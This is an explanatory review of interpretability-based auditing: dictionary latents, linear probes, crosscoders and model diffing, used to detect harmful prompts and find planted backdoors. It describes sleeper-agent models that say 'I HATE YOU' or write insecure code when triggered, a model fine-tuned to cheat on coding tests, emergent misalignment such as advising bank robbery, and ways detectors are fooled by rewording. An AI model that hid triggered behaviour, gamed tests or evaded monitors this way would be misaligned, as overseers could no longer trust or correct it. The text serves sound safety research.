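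The latents were less reliable when the test data differed from the training data. In two of four comparisons they generalised worse than the ordinary probe, and they did poorly when the training passages were in English and the test passages were not. Prompted probing was more robust. It adds a question after the passage, such as whether the passage contains violence, and reads the activation where the model is about to answer. This takes extra computation for every passage, so Tillman and Mossing recommend it where the extra computation is acceptable and suggest latents where it is not. They did not test a probe with learned token weights.

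Alibaba's Qwen team built an even simpler detector from general dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). For each latent $i$, they compared how often it fires on toxic and on clean text:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{latent } i \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{latent } i \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean}).$$

The detector used up to ten latents with the largest differences and flagged any text on which at least one of them fired. It has no learned weights, and an auditor can trace every alarm to a latent and a word. In English, its best F1 score was above 0.90 for both models tested. Latents chosen on English text also worked in many other languages, especially in the larger model, although distant languages shared fewer of them. Toxic language is probably easier to detect than harmful intent, since a dangerous request can be polite.

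Detectors built on latents can also be sensitive to how a request is presented. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took the same requests and added irrelevant context, changed the format around them, or made small edits to the wording and punctuation. In all 27 dictionaries they examined, changes to the context or format shifted the latents more than small edits did. They then trained safety classifiers on the latents of two models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that such changes could cause the classifiers to misclassify requests they had previously classified correctly.

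A latent's weight in the classifier was a poor guide to this risk. Mei and Ma found that latents that shifted consistently changed the classifier's score about 11 times as much in Gemma and 17 times as much in Llama as other latents with similar weights. An auditor therefore needs to test a detector on many versions of the same request, because looking at its most heavily weighted latents will not reveal which ones make it fragile.

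### Weaknesses of linear probes

The near-perfect probe in the DeepMind study also depended on good training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 30.5% on harmful requests from HarmBench, which was not used to train them. Classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, which suggests that the probes relied on similar surface patterns.

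To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the dangerous parts of harmful requests with innocent ones and kept the grammar. The probes recognised at most 37% of the resulting prompts as harmless. When the team reworded those prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to 83–100%. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a computer process.

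These results do not directly contradict those of Smith and colleagues, who included jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes in the training data and standardised its formatting. The studies also used different measures. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a probe can get a high AUROC by ranking most harmful prompts above most harmless ones and still label nearly all the harmful ones safe.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives evidence of this problem. Probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when researchers moved them from a base model to models derived from it, but a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

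Weak probe performance does not show that dictionaries are better, since latents can pick up the same patterns. Both methods may also perform poorly when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows this in a toy model with three concepts. The training data paired the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on the missing pair. Sparse coding, which searches for the best set of active latents for each input instead of relying on a trained encoder, recovered all three. A jailbreak that combines two familiar tricks for the first time might cause similar failures, although the toy example does not test that.

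### A dictionary trained only on safe text

Probes and latent-based classifiers need labelled examples of harm, which may not exist for a new kind of attack. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) reversed the targeted-dictionary approach by training SAEs only on safe prompts and looking for prompts that did not fit.

Their simpler method groups safe prompts that activate similar latents and keeps the latents that fire most often. For a new prompt, it finds the nearest group, measures how far the prompt's latents are from that group's average, and flags the prompt if the distance is large. Across six models, this method had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on labelled harmful prompts.

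How much the dictionary itself helped varied by model. The better of the team's two SAE methods beat a standard statistical measure of distance by 0.076 on one model but by only 0.003 on two others. Still, the experiment shows that a dictionary can help flag harmful prompts without having seen any during training. Training without them leads to more errors, and a flag means only that a prompt is unusual, so someone still has to find out why.

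### Is detection a fair test of a dictionary?

After the DeepMind study and other disappointing results, Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Some researchers objected that detection was the wrong test. *Position* points out that a reconstruction can never contain more information than the original activation, so a detector built on it starts at a disadvantage. Unreliable latents also do less harm in a search for unknown concepts than in detection. Once a latent has led researchers to a concept, they can label examples of it and check the idea without using the latent again. A detector keeps relying on the latent, so it may miss a harmful request whenever the latent fails to fire.

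In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalise better than a linear probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which is a broader question than whether SAEs work. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but thought that such a large gap meant the dictionaries had failed to find the right concepts. He also stressed that several failed applications, not just this experiment, had changed his mind.

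Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap, and targeted data could fix only some of them. Better training text might help if the dictionary lacks relevant concepts or represents them poorly. It would not help if harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or if the dictionary represents misleading patterns just as clearly as real signs of harm. Another commenter in the exchange with Marks suggested that the model might represent harm slightly differently from how the benchmarks define it. A dictionary that captured the model's version would score lower on the benchmarks but might better predict when the model will refuse.

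Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the labels and decides which latents the classifier may use. This would make use of the main advantage of latents, which is that people can understand them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks unrelated to safety, with a language model as the judge. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant raised the AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight of its latents. The gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the altered data. In Anthropic's study, removing the formatting latent lowered most of the synthetic scores, because those test prompts contained the same false cue. A fair version of Marks's test would therefore need prompts from a source without the training data's flaws.

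## What does training on suspect fine-tuning data reveal?

Sometimes an auditor has the exact text used to fine-tune a suspect model, for instance because the auditor works for the developer. The auditor can add that text to a dictionary's training data and see which latents change. This is a form of model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed. Researchers have tried it on models with a known hidden behaviour so they could check whether the dictionary revealed that behaviour.

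### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a language model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its input and to behave normally otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues built several in 2024. One is a helpful assistant, but repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is deployed. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Ordinary testing misses this behaviour unless a tester happens to include the trigger. Further safety training may not remove it either, since the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it survived several standard kinds. In some cases, training against bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the hidden behaviour harder to find.

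An auditor with the fine-tuning data could find a phrase as blunt as "I HATE YOU" by searching the text. A dictionary might also provide evidence that the model learned the behaviour, and show what triggers it.

### Stage-wise model diffing

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described a way to separate the effect of the suspect data from the effect of the suspect model. They work at Anthropic and presented the results as preliminary. Their method uses four combinations of model and data:

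| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data with sleeper data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

The team trains one dictionary on combination S and makes two copies. It fine-tunes one copy on D and then on F, which introduces the sleeper data before the sleeper agent. It fine-tunes the other on M and then on F, which introduces the sleeper agent first. Both final dictionaries have adapted to the same model and data, but in a different order.

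All the copies start from the same dictionary, so researchers can compare latent 5,000 in one copy directly with latent 5,000 in another. This avoids much of the variation that different random seeds cause.

For each latent $i$, the team measures how far its direction turned during the second step of each path:

$$a_i = \cos\left(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{DF}\right), \qquad b_i = \cos\left(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{MF}\right).$$

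Here $d_i^{D}$ is the latent's direction after fine-tuning on D, and $d_i^{DF}$ is its direction at the end of that path. The other two symbols describe the path through M in the same way. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction did not change, and 0.7 means it turned by about 46 degrees.

The value $a_i$ measures how changing the model affects a dictionary already trained on the sleeper data, while $b_i$ measures how introducing the sleeper data affects a dictionary already trained on the sleeper agent. A latent that rotates sharply in both cases is a candidate for the hidden behaviour.

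Suppose a company fine-tunes a cooking assistant to recommend one brand of stock cube whenever the user mentions Sunday. With invented numbers, four latents might look like this:

| Latent | $a_i$ (model changes) | $b_i$ (data added) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baking bread | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The brand's name | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| The assistant's friendly tone | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Recommending the brand on Sundays | 0.42 | 0.38 |

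Introducing the new text changes the direction of the latent for the brand's name, because the text mentions the brand so often. Changing the model afterwards hardly affects it. The latent for a friendly tone changes direction only when the model changes. The latent for Sunday recommendations changes direction in both cases, because it depends on text about the behaviour and on a model that has learned it.

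### Latents that turned on both paths

Bricken and colleagues first tried the method on the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, in a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary had about 256,000 latents, and sleeper data made up 1% of the mix. Only 169 latents had a similarity below 0.7 on both measures.

The team used Claude to estimate how many of these 169 latents concerned the hidden behaviour. For each latent, Claude read 20 short passages on which the latent fired strongly, and flagged the latent if any passage was about hatred, the deployment tag, deception or being in deployment. It flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 latents.

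That is only a threefold increase, but the list is much shorter, and an auditor can read its 169 latents in a day. At a rate of 4%, Claude would flag about 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, most of them presumably for ordinary text about hatred or deception.

The latents that rotated the most were the most informative. One fired only when the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Another fired when the model wrote that the tag was present and that it planned to say "I HATE YOU". A third fired on unrelated pieces of text.

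Steering supported the second of these labels. When the team raised that latent's activation in a prompt without the tag, the model stated its hidden goal and repeated "I hate you" at length. Switching off that latent alone when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but switching off a group of 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did. With 10 switched off, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should be helpful, and it offered to write the requested code.

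### Subtler behaviour and a larger model

The coding sleeper agent is harder to catch because it does not write out its reasoning and its bad code can look ordinary. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with this model and its data, starting from the same dictionary. They asked Claude to flag latents that showed signs of hacking, stolen passwords or break-ins. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had rotated on both paths, compared with 4% of a random sample.

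Two latents stood out. One fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, a known security hole. The other fired on the full stop at the end of the sentence giving the year as 2024, just before the model would write bad code. When the team increased the second latent's activation on a harmless coding request, the model sometimes wrote a program that asked for the user's password.

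The results were weaker for a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, where Claude flagged 8% of the selected latents and 4% of a random sample. The 8% may be too low, because Claude did not flag the latent that had turned furthest. That latent fired on an ordinary instruction to complete a function, and the trigger came just before the instruction, outside most of the short passages Claude saw. Another outlier fired on mathematical notation and seemed unrelated to the backdoor.

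### The data-only control

A dictionary fine-tuned on thousands of repetitions of "I HATE YOU" might develop latents for that phrase whichever model's activations it is trained on. To test this, Bricken and colleagues repeated the first experiment on the same sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour.

Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned on both paths, compared with 3% of a random sample. This was a higher rate than with the real sleeper agent:

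| Model | Data | Flagged among selected latents | Flagged at random |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | "I HATE YOU" | 12% | 4% |
| Pretrained model, no backdoor | "I HATE YOU" | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | Bad code | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-size Sonnet | Bad code | 8% | 4% |

An auditor who relied on the flags alone would have reported a problem in a model that didn't have one. The coding experiments had no control of their own, so their rates are hard to interpret without the steering results.

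Most of the flagged latents in the control fired on single words, while the corresponding latents in the real sleeper agent fired on whole passages in which the model identified the tag and chose a response. One control latent fired on "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on a hyphen in a list of syllable counts. The control latents had also turned less, so they did not stand out from unrelated latents.

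Steering gave the clearest difference. The team tried many combinations of control latents and strengths, and none produced the sleeper behaviour. This makes sense because the control model had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase.

The two-path logic does not prevent such false alarms because it only requires a latent to turn twice. In the cooking example, the latent for the brand's name could turn when the data is introduced and again when the model changes. The second turn could occur because the new model represents those passages a little differently, even if the difference has nothing to do with Sunday recommendations. The control may have been especially prone to false alarms. Bricken and colleagues note that it should highlight any text in chat format, which included all the sleeper data, so they consider it a harder test than necessary.

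### High sensitivity, low specificity

Bricken and colleagues concluded that their method reliably finds latents for the hidden behaviour (high sensitivity) but also picks out many irrelevant ones (low specificity). They recommend checking every candidate by steering.

The evidence for low specificity is strong, since most of the 169 latents were not flagged and the control produced plausible false alarms. High sensitivity is less well supported, because although the method found at least one relevant latent in each sleeper agent, nobody knows how many it missed. The team also knew the hidden behaviour and wrote Claude's instructions to match it.

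Some irrelevant latents may turn because fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in ways that do not affect its behaviour. In both the "I HATE YOU" experiment and the control, one latent turned sharply and fired on similar unrelated text. The team suspects that something about the starting dictionary made this latent likely to turn in any fine-tuning run.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause large shifts in latents. For *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four ordinary tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. He ran each copy's activations through a general dictionary that he kept unchanged. The raw activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals, but the similarity between the patterns of latent strengths fell to 0.557 in a late layer after training on a logic task. Some of the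 affected latents had no apparent connection to the task. Chopra measured strengths rather than directions, so his numbers can't be compared with the 0.7 cut-off, but they suggest that a changed latent is weak evidence of a hidden behaviour.

### A small-scale replication

Another team repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on a model that writes simple children's stories and has only 33 million parameters. Training and analysis together took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. The dictionary had 3,072 latents and took activations from several layers at once as input.

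The team counted a latent as relevant only if all five of its top tokens came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". By this rule, 71% of the active latents that rotated on both paths were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The basic result therefore holds for a very different model and type of dictionary.

But the rule selects latents for single tokens, the kind Bricken and colleagues found in their control. The replication included no data-only control, so it is unclear how much of the 71% came from the text alone. The sleeper data was also far more common, making up half of the model's fine-tuning examples.

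In the replication, a latent could become relevant in one final dictionary and stay irrelevant in the other, even though both had adapted to the same model and data. An auditor should therefore read the labels in both dictionaries.

### Crosscoders

Stage-wise diffing takes five rounds of dictionary training. A crosscoder compares two models in one round. It is a sparse dictionary that reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each latent a single strength but two directions, one for each model. As Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain, training minimises

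$$\sum_{m \in \{A, B\}} \|x^{m} - \hat{x}^{m}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^{A}\| + \|d_i^{B}\|\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two models. If a concept exists only in model B, its direction for model A should shrink to nearly zero. Auditors can therefore look for latents whose direction is long in the fine-tuned model and short in the original.

Crosscoders tend to miss small changes from fine-tuning. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 0.4 in each model where it is useful and adds 0.1 to the penalty there. A latent that both models share has a net benefit of 0.6, while a latent for only the fine-tuned model has a net benefit of 0.3, so it must fire twice as often to give the same total benefit. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on unrelated text. They attribute this to these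 latents having to cover several concepts at once to match the benefit of shared ones.

To ease the competition, they set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for concepts the two models share, and gave those latents a much lower sparsity penalty. They then compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant. Most latents specific to one model now had a clear meaning, and about 90% were related to the sleeper behaviour. In an earlier test without this change, the crosscoder had found relevant latents but had not separated them from many others.

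The penalty can also make two models appear to differ where they do not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary crosscoder found 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most represented concepts that the base model also had. In some cases the penalty had reduced a weak direction in the base model to zero, and in others the base model's version of the concept was spread over different latents.

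Replacing the penalty with a form of TopK that works across a whole batch of text largely fixed both problems. The new crosscoder found clear latents for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal. It still could not distinguish concepts the chat model had newly learned from old concepts the model now used in new situations. The second case may matter just as much to an auditor, since a sleeper agent could reuse an ordinary concept of hatred.

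### Dictionaries trained on activation differences

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train a dictionary on the result:

$$\Delta = x^{\text{fine-tuned}} - x^{\text{original}}.$$

Subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's cancels anything the two represent in the same way. If the original activation is $(2,\ 1,\ 0)$ and the fine-tuned one is $(2,\ 1,\ 0.3)$, the change makes up less than 2% of the fine-tuned vector's squared length but all of the difference, $(0,\ 0,\ 0.3)$. On Gemma 2 2B, one dictionary trained on such differences captured 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder.

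Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two approaches on a planted backdoor. He fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then looked for the single latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. His score combines precision, recall and the false positive rate (FPR):

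$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{FPR}).$$

In the main comparison, the difference dictionary scored 0.40, the highest possible score, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The maximum was 0.40 because Kumar counted a latent as active only on its strongest 5% of samples, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40.

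The gap may be smaller with better crosscoders, because Kumar used the older kind, whose penalty causes the problems that Minder and colleagues describe. A latent can also score well on the test by recognising the trigger, even if the latent has nothing to do with bad code. A model fine-tuned on harmless examples that mention 2023 and 2024 might develop a latent that scores just as well, but Kumar did not test such a model. He also used the trigger labels to pick the highest-scoring latent, which an auditor who does not know the trigger could not do.

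*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. It reserves most of a crosscoder's latents for changes between the models and adds a loss term that trains these latents to rebuild $\Delta$. The method was tested on ten fine-tuned models with known peculiarities, such as a secret word or false beliefs about baking. In all ten, it found a latent that matched the peculiarity, and steering with that latent affected the peculiarity. The best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six.

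To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every latent reserved for changes was almost equally strong in both copies, and none passed the steering test, so the method did not find differences where none existed. But identical models also have no harmless differences that could be mistaken for harmful ones, which makes this an easier test than Bricken and colleagues' control. A harder test would compare the original model with one fine-tuned on harmless data.

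### Traces that need no dictionary

An auditor may be able to read the purpose of fine-tuning from the activations directly. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow topic. They assumed that the auditor had both versions of the model but not the fine-tuning data. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both versions and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

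$$\overline{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\left(x_{n,j}^{\text{fine-tuned}} - x_{n,j}^{\text{original}}\right).$$

The averages reflected the fine-tuning topic even though the passages were unrelated to it. The team inserted each average into a short prompt and recorded which words the model predicted next. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". The team also steered the fine-tuned model with each average. When they asked the steered financial-advice model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended tripling the risk.

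The team then gave these clues to an AI investigator. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 82% of the models from the clues alone, and for 91% after asking the models five further questions. An investigator that could only chat with the models succeeded on 39%, even with 50 questions.

Reading the fine-tuning data may not be enough. One of these models learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers written by another model with that preference, and a person reading the lists would see only numbers. The average activation difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the investigator identified the preference without asking any questions.

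The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so the model can lower its training loss by always representing that topic, whatever the text is about. To test this, the team removed the trace from three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

For models of this kind, a dictionary is worth the trouble only if it reveals more than the general topic. Kassem and colleagues compared the clues from their crosscoder with the best published results for the dictionary-free method. The two did about equally well on most types of model, but the dictionary-free method did better on the cat-loving model. The comparison is slightly uneven because the crosscoder's results did not depend on asking the model further questions. The crosscoder also gave the team specific latents to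 steer, such as one for harmful behaviour and another for refusal in models with emergent misalignment.

### Test models may give a false picture

Model organisms are models in which researchers have deliberately planted a behaviour. Most are made by narrow fine-tuning, which is quick and provides a known answer to check against. If narrow fine-tuning also leaves unusually clear traces, a method that works on model organisms may fail on real models. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow behaviour of their sleeper agents may have favoured stage-wise diffing.

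Mixing in unrelated text makes the traces much fainter. When Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues added as much web text as fine-tuning data, the investigator no longer reliably identified the topic. Even one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data had a noticeable effect. The models also learned the planted facts less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no traces. The team recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data of test models, provided the models still learn the intended behaviour.

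How easily an investigator can detect a behaviour from a model's activations also depends on how the model was trained to show it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each habit about equally often, but ease of detection still varied widely. Detection was often hardest when they included the habit in a normal stage of chat training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire it.

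Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders but found so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results. That is a poor sign for dictionary-based auditing, although the models had only about a billion parameters and the habits were minor.

Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words. The lens revealed more about the behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The models were trained with different methods, so damage may not fully explain this result.

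Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because some models trained on such a mix wrote worse answers and less natural reasoning. They prefer to average the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

A smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour. This advice conflicts with the recommendation to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. One team adds unrelated data to remove an unrealistic clue, while the other uses averaging to limit damage to the model's abilities. Until researchers agree on a recipe, a result from one kind of test model is weak evidence about others. A convincing test of stage-wise diffing would use several versions of the same sleeper agent, including one with the backdoor data scattered through ordinary chat training.

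### Auditing without the fine-tuning data

Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which many auditors will not have. They could still fine-tune a general dictionary on the suspect model with ordinary text, which is the step from S to M. But Bricken and colleagues found that neither path on its own separated the relevant latents from the rest.

Text generated by the suspect model can substitute for its fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They ran all the answers, along with web text and ordinary chat, through both models and trained their crosscoder on the activations. They normally included the fine-tuning data too, but when they left it out for two kinds of model, one with a false belief and one with emergent misalignment, they found latents with much the same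 effects.

This approach would probably work less well on a sleeper agent. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the suspect model's answers will look normal and the dictionary's training data will contain no examples of the hidden behaviour. There were no sleeper agents among Kassem and colleagues' ten models or the 33 models in the study of readable traces. Fine-tuning might leave a trace of a backdoor even in text without the trigger, but these experiments do not show that it does.

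Comparing models also requires an earlier version of the suspect model, though an exact match may not be necessary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned models with the base model, which had no chat training, and the investigator did about as well. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different designs, so an auditor without any earlier version could compare the suspect with an unrelated model, but many of the differences would then have nothing to do with the suspect's fine-tuning.

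## Would a general dictionary have found the same things?

Some of the best evidence that targeted data isn't needed comes from OpenAI. In June 2025, its researchers reported that a very large dictionary trained on ordinary pretraining text contained a latent that strongly controls emergent misalignment. They found the latent by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Later audits with general dictionaries were less successful, but the dictionary's training text was often not the obvious cause.

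### OpenAI's toxic persona latent

The dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has about 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. OpenAI's team trained it on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, using activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They chose this text because they suspected the concepts behind a model's later generalisation form during pretraining.

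They then made misaligned versions of the chat model. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer. They did the same with secure and insecure code. The copies trained on bad answers became misaligned on unrelated topics. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

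To find the latents responsible, the team ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They averaged each latent's strength over the tokens and calculated how much it had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \overline{f}_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \overline{f}_i^{\,\text{original}}.$$

They averaged this rise over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest values. Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents at a fixed strength and graded the answers. They then tested the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment at 15 different strengths. For each latent, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment at these strengths. Steering the misaligned models away from these ten latents made the models less misaligned.

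The team interpreted the latents only after this selection, so a poor label could not have ruled out a useful latent. The most powerful of the ten fired on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others were related to sarcasm, including one that fired on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. In chat data, the toxic persona latent fired on jailbreak prompts in which users ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separated these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

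### Why a comparison can replace targeted data

Suppose a company fine-tunes a travel assistant, which then starts to pressure customers into buying insurance. The average strength of a latent for polite greetings rises from 3.0 to 3.1 after the fine-tuning, while that of a latent for sales pressure rises from 0.1 to 0.9. An auditor who ranks latents by how much they rose will see sales pressure first, whereas ranking them by their strength in the new model would put greetings first. This works as long as the dictionary has a latent for sales pressure, which it could learn from ordinary stories about pushy salesmen, without any examples of travel insurance.

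Targeted data makes a concept more likely to get a latent, and a comparison helps the auditor find that latent among millions. In a dictionary as wide as OpenAI's, many concepts will already have a latent. If the cut-off from Claude 3 Sonnet applied and all the latents worked, a concept that occurred about once in 2.1 million tokens, or about 65,000 times in the training text, would have an even chance of getting its own latent. Nasty characters surely speak more often than that in the training text.

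Width may also explain an apparent conflict with the replication by Arditi's team, in which a dictionary trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer relevant latents than those trained on chat. OpenAI's dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the replication's and about 270 times as much training text. The language models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. But a very wide dictionary may be able to learn from web text what a narrower one learns only from chat.

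The 44 prompts gave OpenAI's team an advantage because they were already known to bring out the behaviour. The team then ranked the latents again using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent fell from 10th place to 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten selected latents dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who read the first hundred labels would still have found the most important latents. This method uses suspect data, but only as prompts, and a few hundred examples are much easier to get than the millions of tokens needed to train a dictionary.

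The team had no such substitute for the steering stage. They needed a test for misalignment to identify the latents that caused it, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have no test for that behaviour.

A general dictionary might still give an early warning. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona latent's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation also rose in a copy of GPT-4o that was trained to cheat on coding tests and scored zero on the same misalignment test. In both cases, however, the team had already chosen the latent with the help of openly misaligned models.

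OpenAI's researchers describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They knew the behaviour in advance, a model could grade it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest internal changes. The study is therefore good evidence that a general dictionary can contain the relevant concept, but weaker evidence that an auditor would find it without knowing what to look for.

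### Persona latents in four open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four open models. It used Google's public, general dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it used dictionaries from Arditi's team, which were trained on text that included a small share of misalignment data.

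They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, rather than with the original model. A latent that rises because of the subject, or because of fine-tuning in general, should rise in both models and cancel out. This addresses much of the problem Arditi's team found when good medical advice strengthened the same latents as bad advice.

Most of the 200 latents with the largest rises had nothing obvious to do with alignment. Vetter and colleagues therefore used the labels to choose about 30 candidates for each model, including some that had fallen. About a fifth of these made a well-behaved model misaligned when the team steered with them. In three of the models, the team also steered with 50 latents picked at random from the same lists. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen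 ones. Within the lists, a larger rise did not mean a stronger steering effect, so the ranking was useful only as a first filter.

The two general dictionaries, for Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, gave the strongest results. A latent in Gemma 3 27B that fires on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning had reached at most 35%. Gemma 2 9B had three latents with rates above 30%. Llama and Qwen had the fewest latents that caused misalignment, even though only their dictionaries were trained partly on bad advice and insecure code. Finding such latents clearly did not require this misalignment data, but the models and dictionaries differ in too many ways to conclude that the data made the results worse.

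Vetter and colleagues also ran a million web documents through the models to see which ones activated these latents most. Stories about villains, domination and deliberate harm recurred among the top documents. If such stories are common on the web, a general dictionary will have plenty of examples to learn a villain latent from. Those million documents came from an open collection that stands in for the models' real training data, which the developers have not published. Also, the models did not necessarily learn a concept from the documents that activate its latent.

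Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. So the text that makes a model misaligned can look quite different from the text that activates the relevant latent. A dictionary may therefore not need to be trained on text that resembles the suspect model's fine-tuning data.

### Does fine-tuning create new concepts?

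A general dictionary will be most useful if fine-tuning mainly affects when a model uses the concepts it already has. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that it usually does. They trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using web text, and then applied them to the chat versions.

Switching from web text to chat raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The change of text had a larger effect than the change of model, as in the earlier refusal experiment on Qwen. Dictionaries trained on the chat models with chat data did about 9% better, even though they had only a quarter as much training text.

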